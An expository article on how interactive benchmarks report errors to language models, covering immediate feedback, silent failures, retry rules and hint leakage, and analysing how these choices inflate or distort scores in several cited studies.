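# Immediate Feedback and Silent Failure in Interactive Tests of Model Reasoning

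## What a model is told when it errs, and why it matters to the score

An interactive test gives a language model a task that takes many steps, such as a puzzle, a card game or a simulated household, and a program responds to each step. Researchers use these tests to measure how well models reason and plan over long tasks. The score is usually the share of tasks the model finishes. Tests differ a good deal in what the program sends back after a wrong step, and this affects the score.

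In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. If a model places disc 5 on disc 3 on its fortieth move, the program can reject the move, leave the discs where they were, and tell the model that disc 5 is larger than disc 3 and that it must choose another move. The model loses one turn. Alternatively, the program can accept the same move and the two hundred after it without comment, and leave a grading script to find the mistake at the end. In that case the model probably fails the whole puzzle, since every later move builds on a position that the rules forbid.

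A test's *feedback regime* is its set of rules for reporting errors to the model. Under *immediate feedback*, the test reports an error before the model's next step. A *silent failure* is an error that the test does not report to the model, so the model continues unless it detects the error itself. A program or answer key, usually called the *checker*, determines whether a step or an answer is correct. Most tests with silent failures also have a checker, but its results go to the researcher instead of the model.

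### Four choices behind a feedback regime

Whoever builds the test makes four choices, whether or not they think of them as choices.

They decide when the model hears about an error: straight after the wrong step, a turn later, or with the final grade.

Test designers decide how much a model is told when it errs. The least informative option is a *retry without feedback*, where the model simply gets another attempt. (If the program offers a retry only after wrong answers, the offer is in effect a verdict.) A *verdict* is only "right" or "wrong", though even that rules out an answer and so carries some information. *Localised feedback* adds where the error lies or which rule the step broke. Some checkers also suggest a correction. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote small verification programs for household, shopping and crafting tasks. Each one returns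 a decision on whether an action may go ahead, an error message, and a suggested revision. Such a program solves part of the problem for the model.

After a wrong move, the program must also determine the state of the task. It can apply the move, ignore it, roll it back, or replace it with a default move. Ignoring a move and rolling it back have the same result in a puzzle that exists only as text, but they differ when the move has already changed something. For example, if a robot arm drops a card halfway across the table, rolling back the move requires putting the card back where it was.

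The last choice is the penalty for an error. An error can have no penalty, use up a turn, take time off the clock, take one of a fixed number of lives, or lose the game. This choice is easy to overlook because the penalty is often set in another part of the rules. For example, if a test has no stated penalty for wrong moves but stops every run at thirty steps, each wrong move uses up one thirtieth of the steps allowed.

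How much an error message helps depends on what the player can do after receiving it. A detailed message is no use if the game ends when it arrives, but a bare "wrong" can help a lot if the player has unlimited retries without penalty.

### Silence of different kinds

An error can leave traces even when the model gets no error message, and how hard the error is to catch depends on what the model sees afterwards.

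Sometimes an error changes the state in a way the model can see. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models build LEGO structures with two simulated robot arms. In one run, a two-brick structure drifted by about 21 mm. GPT-6, running in OpenAI's Codex agent software, received new camera images after each action, but it attributed the shift to minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. Every later placement depended on interpreting the shift correctly.

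In other tests the program ignores the action and shows the unchanged state again. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) asks models to make items on a copy of the crafting screen from the video game Minecraft. An invalid command gets a specific message, such as that the source and target slots must differ or that the quantity must be between 1 and 64. A valid command that has no effect gets no message. For example, the list of messages has no entry for a move out of an empty slot. The model sees the same goal and inventory as before and has to work out that nothing moved. There is no penalty, but the run stops after 30 steps.

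Their figures suggest that most failures triggered no error message. When Llama 3.3 70B, by now an old model, could write down its thoughts between moves, it triggered an average of only 0.03 error messages per task, yet it finished just 26% of the solvable tasks. It therefore failed the other 74% almost entirely without error messages, and better messages for invalid commands could hardly have helped.

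A model gets the least feedback when it receives none until the end, as when it writes out a whole solution in one pass. A test can also report one kind of error during the task and withhold feedback on another. In one of the photography tasks that Dai and colleagues set, the program reports when the robot arm can't reach a camera position, but it withholds its scores for the pictures until the model has submitted them.

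The meaning of silence also depends on what the program normally reports. If it reports every illegal move, the model can treat the absence of a message as confirmation that a move was legal. Over 255 legal moves it gets 255 confirmations, in addition to any rejections, and never needs to recheck whether the position is legal, though a legal move may still lead away from the goal. If the program doesn't report illegal moves, the model can't infer from silence that a move was legal. A tool that returns a wrong result without an error message can lead to the same mistake.

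*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tests models with the cooperative video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which two models must defuse a bomb that only one can see, using a manual that only the other has. The designers wanted the model at the bomb to learn about its mistakes from the screen alone, without any message in words. In early trials, however, their software returned the neutral line "Final response processed" after each action, and the models took it as confirmation. After a wrong action, a model would often hallucinate a green light and congratulate its partner, and the pair would spend several turns agreeing how well they had done while the clock ran down. Parekh and colleagues changed the interface to remove the line. They report that this happened repeatedly but give no counts, so their account is evidence that models can mistake a neutral message for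 approval, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### The abilities that a score can mix

A model can finish a puzzle in several ways, and a count of finished puzzles doesn't distinguish between them. It may get each step right the first time, or it may make a mistake and then notice, locate and correct it. Those are three separate skills. For example, a model may notice that the position at move 90 looks odd but fail to trace the problem back to a mistake at move 40. A model with access to a checker may do none of this and just try moves until the checker accepts one.

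A player who is told of each error can get surprisingly far by search. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, so there are only six ways to choose a peg to move from and a peg to move to. If the checker rejects every illegal move, a player can find a legal one by trying the six, without understanding the rule about sizes. That alone won't solve the puzzle, because most legal moves don't lie on the shortest path. But if the checker also rejects every move off the shortest path, it supplies all the knowledge needed for the solution, and a player who understands nothing can solve the eight-disc puzzle in at most 6 × 255 = 1,530 tries by not repeating a rejected move from the same position.

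Researchers compare feedback loops with *resampling*, which means drawing fresh, independent attempts at the same problem, because some of the improvement that seems to come from a feedback message may come only from having another attempt.

Each kind of feedback tests a different mix of these abilities. When the program rejects a bad move and gives the reason, the model only has to correct the move or search for another, and its first-time accuracy affects little except the number of calls. When the program judges only a complete answer, it reveals that there is an error, but the model has to find it. If the program ignores the action and shows the unchanged state, the model has to notice the error, but the fault must be in the action it just took. An error that corrupts the state is harder in every respect, because the model must notice it, trace it back and repair the damaged position,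 if repair is possible. When there is no feedback until the end, the score depends on getting things right the first time. Even then, a model that reasons at length can fix mistakes in its draft before submitting it, so self-correction may affect the score without being visible in the submitted answer.

Revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a correct one, so measuring it takes two numbers. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong first answers that are correct after revision. The *retention rate* is the share of correct first answers that are still correct after revision. A model that changes its answer whenever anyone asks it to look again can have a high recovery rate but a low retention rate.

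The LEGO runs illustrate how a model can detect an error without fully correcting it. Dai and colleagues sorted the models' responses to physical accidents into successful recovery, failed or incomplete recovery, and accidents that the model missed or misread. The counts were 4, 1 and 1 for GPT-6 in Codex and 5, 4 and 2 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, each out of 10 cases. Because these add up to 6 and 11, they're better read as a collection of cases than as rates. In one case, the base brick had moved and turned upside down. Opus 5 detected that it was out of place, fetched it and put it back in position, but left it upside down and kept building on top of it.

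### The arithmetic of 255 moves

The shortest solution of the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, whatever came before. If a single wrong move spoils the run, the chance of a clean run is

0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. A model that is right 99 times in 100 fails more than nine puzzles in ten.

If the program instead rejects every wrong move, leaves the discs where they are and asks again, with the same 0.99 chance of success each time, the whole puzzle takes an average of 255 / 0.99, or about 258, calls. The standard deviation is about 1.6 calls, so more than 99 runs in 100 finish within 263 calls. With any sensible cap on the number of calls, the model scores close to 100%. Its reliability per move is unchanged, but it makes two or three extra calls per puzzle on average.

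Many tests fall between these extremes, allowing retries but limiting errors. The same calculation shows how much the score depends on that limit. For comparison, the table adds a weaker model that is right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Finished runs at 99% per move | Finished runs at 90% per move |
|---|---|---|
| Any error ends the run | 7.7% | fewer than 1 in a billion |
| The third error ends the run | 53% | fewer than 1 in a billion |
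| Two errors in a row end the run | 97.5% | 7.7% |
| Three errors in a row end the run | 99.97% | 77% |
| No limit on errors | nearly all, in about 258 calls | nearly all, in about 283 calls |

In the bottom row the two models look almost the same, although one errs ten times as often. A test under that rule can hardly distinguish them unless it also reports the number of calls. 7.7% appears twice because a model that is wrong one time in ten is wrong twice in a row one time in a hundred.

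All the rows with retries rest on two assumptions, and real tasks strain both.

The first assumption is that the checker detects every error. Suppose it catches only a share *d* of the wrong moves, and any wrong move it accepts spoils the run. The chance that an accepted move is right is then 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − *d*)). With no limit on retries, 77% of runs finish with no wrong move accepted if the checker catches nine errors in ten, and 28% do if it catches half. Illegal moves are easy to catch and unwise ones usually aren't, so *d* can be well below 1 even when the checker has no bugs. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal move in the wrong direction does little damage because the player can take it back later, but many tasks don't allow that.

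The other assumption is that retries are independent. A model may instead give the same wrong move every time it meets a certain position. If one position in a thousand is like that, about 23% of runs will hit at least one of them in 255 moves, and no number of retries will help. If all of the model's errors are like that, the share of finished runs falls back to 7.7%. Wen and colleagues identify this as a common failure of agents in long tasks, where an agent may repeatedly try to put an object somewhere without first doing what the environment requires. Dependence can also help the model, since being told which rule it broke should make its second try better than its first. Finding out how much better requires an experiment.

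### What current benchmarks do with an invalid action

The rules used in practice vary about as widely as those in the table, sometimes within a single competition. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, each with its own rules for invalid actions.

- In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields, two invalid actions in a row lose the game. Errors that don't follow one another don't add up.
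- In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma the program replaces an invalid choice with "cooperate", and nobody can lose by forfeit.
- In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues to a teammate, an illegal clue ends the game at once. Other malformed actions may only cost the turn.
- In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player. If the player with the role of doctor or detective makes an invalid choice, the program silently corrects it.

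The recorded error rates reflect both how hard each game is and how lenient its rules are. In the final stage, the share of games with at least one error was 8.5% for Colonel Blotto, 38.6% for Codenames, 50.3% for Secret Mafia, and zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *MINDGAMES* attributes the zero partly to the automatic replacement. The replacement can also lower a player's score. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3; against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. An agent that meant to defect but got the format wrong therefore loses one or two points per opponent. The logs keep the malformed text, but the error statistics count the game as error-free.

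In Codenames, 339 of 879 games ended because a model gave an illegal clue, the only kind of error recorded. All 339 could have continued if the program had rejected the clue and asked for another.

Secret Mafia shows how such rules can affect a ranking. The top agent among the smaller models made an error in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of them and forfeited 61. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so many wins came after little play. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' errors. It suggests that the leaderboard of a similar contest should be read as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median game that breaks off does so before half its expected length. That seems right for Secret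 Mafia. The comparison across games is weaker evidence about the effect of the rules, because a choice between two words is also much easier to format than a night of secret votes. Isolating the effect of a rule would take *matched conditions*, versions of one test item that differ only in the feedback given.

ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation that researchers have used for years, answers an action it can't carry out with "Nothing happens." This in effect marks the last action as failed but doesn't show why. The model may have named an object that isn't there, been standing in the wrong place, or used a phrase the program doesn't recognise. Wen and colleagues used the observation after each action to sort the attempts in their training runs into valid and failed ones, then compared the two groups to find which conditions the failed attempts had missed. A model in the middle of a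 task has to work out the missing condition as it goes.

Dai and colleagues used a rule close to the fourth row of the table for their tabletop games. The model picks a legal move in Hanabi, Regicide or Pandemic, and a simulated robot carries it out. If the robot fails to move a card or a piece, the program puts the object back, leaves the game as it was and lets the model try again. The program aborts the game after three failed attempts in a row, and it never plays a random legal move in the model's place. The arithmetic probably makes this rule look better than it is, since a piece that was out of the arm's reach on one attempt will still be out of reach on the next unless the model changes its plan.

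The bomb game explains formatting errors in words but signals reasoning errors only visually. When a model's reply contains no usable action, the software replaces it with "do nothing" and explains on the following turn why the model missed its turn. When the reply is usable but cuts the wrong wire, a light flashes red, a strike appears above the timer, and the countdown speeds up, all without explanation. The third strike ends the game.

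The penalties also differ, since a strike takes one of three lives and a botched reply uses up one turn of the player at the bomb. In the version where the clock stops while the models think, that player has about 60 to 100 turns per main mission, because each turn uses about three seconds and the ten main missions last between 180 and 300 seconds.

Parekh and colleagues delayed the format messages deliberately. By the time the explanation arrives, the model has a new picture of the bomb, and they wanted it to respond to that picture. They found that when the message told the model to produce a valid action, or even to check its output, models tended to repeat the action they had just failed to make, even though the situation had changed. A plain description of what had happened on the previous turn avoided this. They offered no immediate retry in either version of the game, although one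 was feasible with the clock stopped, because they wanted a botched turn to count the same in both.

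## Telling a model that its answer is wrong

The simplest interactive test has a single step. A model gives a complete answer, the checker rejects it, and the model tries again. There are no intermediate moves to get wrong, so any improvement comes from the rejection, from further thought or from luck. In a multiple-choice test, the rejection rules out one option without stating the answer, so even a model that knows nothing about the subject has a better chance on its next guess.

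### How much a rejection conveys

Suppose a player gives its own answer a probability *q* of being right. The other possible answers share the remaining 1 − *q*. When the checker rejects the answer, that remainder has to grow to 1, so the player divides the probability of every surviving answer by 1 − *q*. The true answer is one of the survivors. In bits, where one bit means a doubling of the probability, the rejection has raised the true answer by

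−log₂(1 − *q*)

With four equally likely options, *q* is 1/4. Learning that its answer is wrong raises the probability of each remaining option from 1/4 to 1/3 and gives the player 0.415 of the 2 bits it needs to be certain.

A guesser can use those bits to raise its score by eliminating rejected options. With *k* options, it corrects on average 1/(*k* − 1) of its errors on the first retry, since the right answer is equally likely to be any of the remaining options. After *r* retries, it has corrected on average *r*/(*k* − 1) of them.

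| Possible answers | Bits from one rejection | Errors a guesser corrects on the next try | Rejections that settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 33.3% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.322 | 25% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 11.1% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.1% | 999 |

The bottom row fits AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A player with no idea of the answer learns almost nothing from hearing that a guess is wrong, because that rules out only one of 1,000 possible answers.

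Real models favour some answers over others, so a rejection can convey more information. A model that was 75% sure of its answer to a four-option question gets 2 bits from a rejection. It may still end up less certain than before, because it now has three options at 1/3 each. A model that was 50% sure of a wrong AIME answer gets one bit, but this helps only if it has a good second candidate among the other 999 numbers. All of this applies only to limited solvers, because a mathematics problem determines its own answer and a perfect reasoner would never need a verdict.

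### A bare verdict with four options

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured how models respond when told only that their answer is wrong. They used 709 items from MalAlgoQA, a set of mathematics questions. Each item gives a question, an answer that may be wrong, and four short rationales, and the model has to pick the rationale that leads to that answer. The task tests whether a model can work out how someone reached an answer more than whether it can solve the problem.

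After the first pass, the researchers checked the model's answer against the answer key. They told the model if its answer was incorrect and asked for a revised one, or confirmed that it was correct and invited the model to confirm or reconsider. They ran this ten times with each of five models from 2024 and early 2025, all now old.

Guessing at random among the rationales that haven't been rejected would correct 33.3% of errors. Llama 3.1 405B corrected 16.8%, Mistral Large 17.1%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%. Llama and Mistral therefore did about half as well as random guessing, and GPT-4o matched it. Retention of correct answers was high, between 97% and 99.9%, as it should be when the checker confirms that those answers are right.

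Mistral Large shows how the two rates combine. It got 75.0% of the items right at first, recovered 17.1% of its errors and retained 97.8% of its correct answers:

0.750 × 0.978 + 0.250 × 0.171 ≈ 0.776

Mistral Large corrected about 30 of its 177 errors but changed about 12 correct answers to wrong ones after the checker had confirmed them. Its accuracy rose by 2.6 points. If it had kept every confirmed answer and replaced each rejected one with a random guess among the other three options, its expected accuracy would have been 0.750 + 0.250/3, or 83.3%, a gain of 8.3 points.

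| Model | First answers | After verdicts | First answers plus blind elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 87.2% | 88.6% |

All four models finish below the guesser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected more errors than the guesser but also abandoned 2.7% of its correct answers, which put it behind overall. DeepSeek-R1 started at 94.8% accuracy, which left about 37 errors per run. Its recovery rate implies roughly 15 corrections, compared with 12 from guessing, which is weak evidence that it corrected them by reasoning.

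Random guessing would give a recovery rate of 33.3%, so ignorance alone can't explain a rate of 17%. Either the model repeats the answer that the checker rejected, or it chooses another wrong rationale more often than the right one. Tao and colleagues suggest that a binary signal is often too weak to overturn a confident wrong belief. That seems plausible, but distinguishing between the two explanations would require a count of repeated answers, which the recovery rates don't provide.

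They also say the verdict supplies exactly one bit per item, but a right-or-wrong message conveys at most one bit on average, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If a model is right 75% of the time and assigns each answer that probability of being correct, the average is 0.81 bits. For a model as accurate as DeepSeek-R1, it is about 0.3 bits, most of which comes from the rare rejections.

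Asking the models to reconsider without telling them whether they were right hardly changed their accuracy. Mistral Large went from 75.0% to 74.1%, and in a later run GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%. The five main models could partly detect their errors, revising wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. But right answers were far more numerous, and a revised wrong answer could still be wrong. Human crowdworkers improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average under the same rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether they agreed, which may encourage unnecessary changes.

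### An answer key that only stops the loop

A checker can raise a model's score without showing the model a verdict. By 2023 several groups had reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of those experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that much of the improvement had depended on the answer key.

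In the procedure they copied, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again, for up to two rounds. After each answer, the program checks it against the answer key and stops if it is right. The prompts never state that an answer is wrong, but the program prompts for a review only when it is. The model therefore never revises a correct answer, which makes the retention rate 100% by construction.

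When Huang and colleagues used an answer key so that GPT-3.5 reviewed only its wrong answers, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, and from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Without the key, GPT-3.5 reviewed every answer, and after two rounds its accuracy fell to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA and 74.7% on GSM8K. GPT-4, tested on samples of 200 questions, fell from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA and from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA probably comes from the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, so a model that follows the instruction can easily switch to one of them.

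They also computed how well guessing would do. Their guesser keeps the model's first answers, uses the answer key to decide when to stop, and picks at random among the options it hasn't tried.

| CommonSenseQA | First answer | Two rounds with the key | Two rounds of guessing with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 91.0% |

GPT-3.5 beat the guesser by less than two points. GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 36 errors, where guessing would have corrected 18. After four rounds the guesser scores 100%, having run out of wrong options. (The formula printed in the paper, *x* + (1 − *x*)/(5 − *k*) for the round after round *k*, counts one option too many, but the results in the table are right.)

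GSM8K has no options to eliminate, so elimination can't explain GPT-3.5's gain of 8.4 points there. Having a second and third attempt may be enough to explain it. Huang and colleagues object more broadly to using an answer key in mathematics, because anyone who has the answer doesn't need the model to find it. They accept correctness feedback for programming, where a developer can run tests without knowing the solution.

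### Up to ten rounds with a perfect checker

A model that guesses would still fall some way short of a perfect score with two retries, but more recent experiments have allowed many more. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call Thought-ICS on eight open-weight models. Each model wrote out its reasoning one step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the program told the model so, but not where the error was. The model then named a step as the first faulty one, and the program deleted that step and everything after it and let the model continue from there.

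LLaMA 3B, the smallest model, went from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. With the same kind of verdict, it went only from 7% to 12% on AIME.

The number of rounds explains much of this. The main comparison methods could run for up to ten rounds. Thought-ICS probably had about the same limit, since LLaMA 3B averaged 8.9 corrections on problems that took more than one. On a four-option question, rejecting three different answers leaves only the right one. The model couldn't deliberately eliminate options, because the program didn't show it its rejected answers, but random guessing works nearly as well. A guesser with no memory finds the right option within ten tries 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. On AIME, the same guesser would find the right answer in ten tries only about 1% of the time.

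The model therefore doesn't need to know any science to make the jump on GPQA. A majority vote over ten samples, which uses no checker, reached only 23%, as we would expect if most of the model's answers were close to guesses and the checker picked out the ones that happened to be right.

Part of the reported gain also came before the first verdict, because writing the reasoning step by step often raised accuracy by itself. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, went from 24% to 70% on AIME, but it already scored 65% on its first step-by-step attempt. Its ordinary solutions had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which may have cut many of them short. For a fairer measure of the verdicts' effect, the table starts from the first step-by-step answer and averages over the eight models.

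| Test | Answer format | Before verdicts | After verdicts | Errors recovered | Errors a memoryless guesser recovers in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | five options | 80% | 93% | 66% | 89% |
| GPQA | four options | 40% | 66% | 44% | 94% |
| AMC 2023 | open | 52% | 75% | 49% | few |
| MATH, hardest level | open | 38% | 58% | 31% | very few |
| AIME | open | 33% | 44% | 17% | about 1% |

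Chance could account for the whole gain on the two multiple-choice tests, but not on the three open-answer tests, which are all competition-style mathematics. On those, the loop continued until the model produced a right answer that it was capable of but hadn't found at first. Format isn't the only factor. The models recovered a larger share of their errors on AMC 2023, which has open answers, than on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, presumably because the AMC problems are easier for them. Separating the effect of the options from the effect of difficulty would require asking the same questions in both formats.

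Samanta and colleagues found that Thought-ICS did much better than a version that looks for the error in ordinary continuous reasoning. But on problems with more than one correction, Thought-ICS averaged 8.5 rounds and the ordinary version averaged 4.3. Some of the advantage may come from having about twice as many tries, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same budget. The researchers leave open whether Thought-ICS corrects errors or just resamples in an orderly way.

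### From verdicts to comments

Feedback in words can convey far more than whether an answer is right, and a small change in wording greatly changes how much it conveys. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house and what they drink. The checker normally reports an error as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". In a weaker condition, it reports only that the name is not Alice. If five names are equally likely, the weaker message conveys 0.32 bits and the usual one conveys the full 2.32. The checker reports up to four such errors per turn. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes has 25 cells, so seven messages could in principle give the entire solution.

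For science questions, Choi and colleagues used a version of GPQA without answer options, so a model could not work by elimination. A model with access to the correct answer wrote a critique of the earliest serious error and suggested a fix, and the researchers removed any statement of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 10.3% to 46.0% after nine rounds. In another condition, a second program used the critique to rewrite the faulty sentence in the model's solution and cut the text that depended on it. The model continued from the repaired text and reached 69.1%, though part of the solution was no longer its own work.

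In programming tests, a hint can reveal more than intended. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues had one model interview another about its code. The interviewer had a reference solution and instructions to give minimal hints. In a published example, OpenAI's o3-mini had failed to load a set of product reviews in the required way. The hint included the file to change, the function to call, and the exact dataset and configuration names to use, which made it much closer to a line of the solution than to a minimal hint. Feedback can also help without containing code or an answer. For example, giving a model the length of the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle narrows its search.

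### Keeping the answer out of the comment

When the model that writes the comments has the solution, the researchers have to prevent it from revealing the answer. The usual safeguard is *answer masking*, in which a program searches each comment for the final answer and blanks it out.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of feedback across nine tests: a bare verdict, a comment that the solver wrote itself after seeing the correct answer, and a comment from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the answer and, where one existed, the worked solution. The solver had up to ten rounds at each problem and saw all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. A filter removed the correct answer from the feedback, blanking every way of writing the correct letter in multiple-choice tests and every listed form of the answer in trivia tests.

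This keeps the final answer out of the comments, but Jiang and colleagues deliberately left in intermediate steps so that the comments would still make sense. For five-digit multiplication, the worked solution splits the product into smaller ones that a solver would only have to add up, so they masked these partial products too. For multiplication in base 16, which is harder, they masked only the final sum and left the partial products visible. No model got past 20% on that task in ten rounds, though errors in the comments may account for some of the failures.

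The researchers also considered whether solvers could find answers by elimination. Ten attempts are enough to try every option in MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and in MMLU Pro, which has up to ten. They found that most solvers tended to repeat one or two choices across many rounds, even after the checker had rejected them, rather than work through the options. Deliberate elimination therefore seems to have been uncommon, but a solver that switches once and happens to pick the right option still scores the point. A guessing baseline would have shown how often to expect that. The settings probably also encouraged repetition, because every solver except Claude 3.7 with extended thinking ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

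One remedy was to filter out rejected answers for the model. The program drew 25 answers at a higher temperature, discarded any that matched an earlier rejected answer, and chose at random among the rest. This improved scores on both multiple-choice and open tests, whereas a higher temperature alone did little. Evidently, the solvers had scored lower because they repeated rejected answers.

Written comments helped considerably more than verdicts alone. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME 2024, against 46.6% with verdicts alone. On GPQA it finished at 96.5%, against 85.9%. The gain was smaller on GPQA, but there was also less room for improvement, and the comments removed about three quarters of the remaining errors there, compared with half on AIME. The smaller gain may not mean, then, that a rejection already gives a four-option solver most of what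 it needs, though the calculation above predicts something like that. The AIME figures rest on 30 problems, so the difference of 26.7 points is eight problems.

The title refers to the finding that solvers levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good comments. Even the best solvers fell 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 on four of the tests. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use sound feedback, and human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of a sample.

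The examples suggest some caution about what counts as sound feedback. Llama 4 Scout had answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was a long paragraph about considering the timeline and the crop that came first, but it conveyed little beyond the fact that wheat was wrong. The model should then have picked something else, but it answered wheat again.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) checked for leaked solutions instead of masking them. A teacher model sees the solution and comments on a student model's failed attempts. A program searched every comment for the solution, and a separate model, given the question, the solution and the comment, judged whether the teacher had revealed it. The two checks flagged 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between the student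 models tested.

But a comment can pass both checks and still solve much of the problem for the student. In one applied mathematics problem, the student had set up a simplified equation for a region near the boundary. The teacher said that the term −2*y* shouldn't be there. The student changed its scaling, got the right equation and solved the problem. The teacher hadn't revealed the answer, but it had pointed to the decisive mistake and shown how to recognise the correction. The leak rate of 0.3% covers only disclosed answers, and there is no comparable figure for disclosed steps.

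Even with such help, the four frontier models that Klissarov and colleagues tested (GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models) left many problems unsolved after several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated its wrong answer word for word after a precise correction. These models are more than a year old, so the results are better evidence that models can differ in how well they use corrections than of how well current models use them.

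### Whether using a hint is an ability of its own

Defenders of interactive tests can reasonably reply that people who work with a model correct it all the time, and that a model that can turn a correction into a better answer is more useful than one that can't. Even if a hint contains half the solution, the model still has to understand it, fit it into its own work and avoid breaking the parts that were right. The failures just described show that models don't do this reliably. Rontogiannis and colleagues add that in a programming task with dependent parts, a model that can't load the data can't be tested on whether it can train a classifier. A hint that helps it load the data lets the test assess the training as well.

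The best evidence that this is a separate ability comes from Klissarov and colleagues. On a set of hard applied mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy on the first try, but GPT-5 improved more after the teacher's comments. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in two ways. Ordinary training on single answers raised its first-try accuracy as much as training on dialogues with a teacher did, but only the dialogue training gave it an advantage that grew with each round of comments. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics dialogues, the skill carried over to language puzzles, where its score with a teacher rose from 42% to 56%. Ordinary training did not change that score.

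If the abilities are separate, a test with comments should sometimes rank models differently from a test without them. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) found such differences in *When Benchmarks Talk*. They cut each problem statement in three sets of programming problems down to one sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the full statement and a correct solution, played the user and commented on each attempt for up to five steps. They compared ten models' results on this test with the same models' single attempts at the full statement.

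On LiveCodeBench, one of the three sets, some models moved by four places between the static and interactive rankings. When the user suggested changes to the code, the distance between the two rankings ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 across the three sets, where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. The strongest models mostly stayed near the top, and the weaker ones moved more.

The results don't show clearly which ability changed the models' rankings. The user's comments restored information that the researchers had removed from the problem, so a model could rise in the rankings by picking up requirements from the conversation, by using criticism well, or by having more attempts. The missing information had a large effect. On the APPS problems, models passed an average of 33.5% of test cases with the full statement, but 3.4% when they had to criticise their own work using the one-sentence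 version. With the user's code suggestions they passed 42.8%, more than with the full statement, which suggests that the comments also supplied some of the solution. LiveCodeBench contributed only 70 problems, so models with similar scores could also swap places by chance.

In 4–23% of cases, depending on the type of comment and the problem set, the simulated user was also wrong about whether the code worked. Models often improved anyway. After comments of a sentence or a paragraph, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its code as often when the user's verdict was wrong as when it was right. The benefit must have come from something other than the verdict, such as the restored requirements or the extra attempt. Klissarov and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that training a model to accept corrections could make it accept bad ones. A model that accepts every correction would still score well on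 a test in which the teacher is always right.

How well models use hints is also hard to measure because they don't all receive the same ones. The comments respond to each model's errors, and a model gets more of them if it keeps failing. Under the ten-round rule in *Feedback Friction*, a model that needs nine comments, each written with its earlier failures in view, can get the same full marks for a problem as a model that needs only one.

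## The 8-puzzle with three kinds of retry

When a model answers a question in one step, every retry starts from the same question. In a puzzle with many moves, the program must also choose the position where each retry starts, and that choice can help the model more than any message. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tests models on a sliding puzzle with three kinds of retry: one with no message, one with a message that names the error, and one with that message plus a hint.

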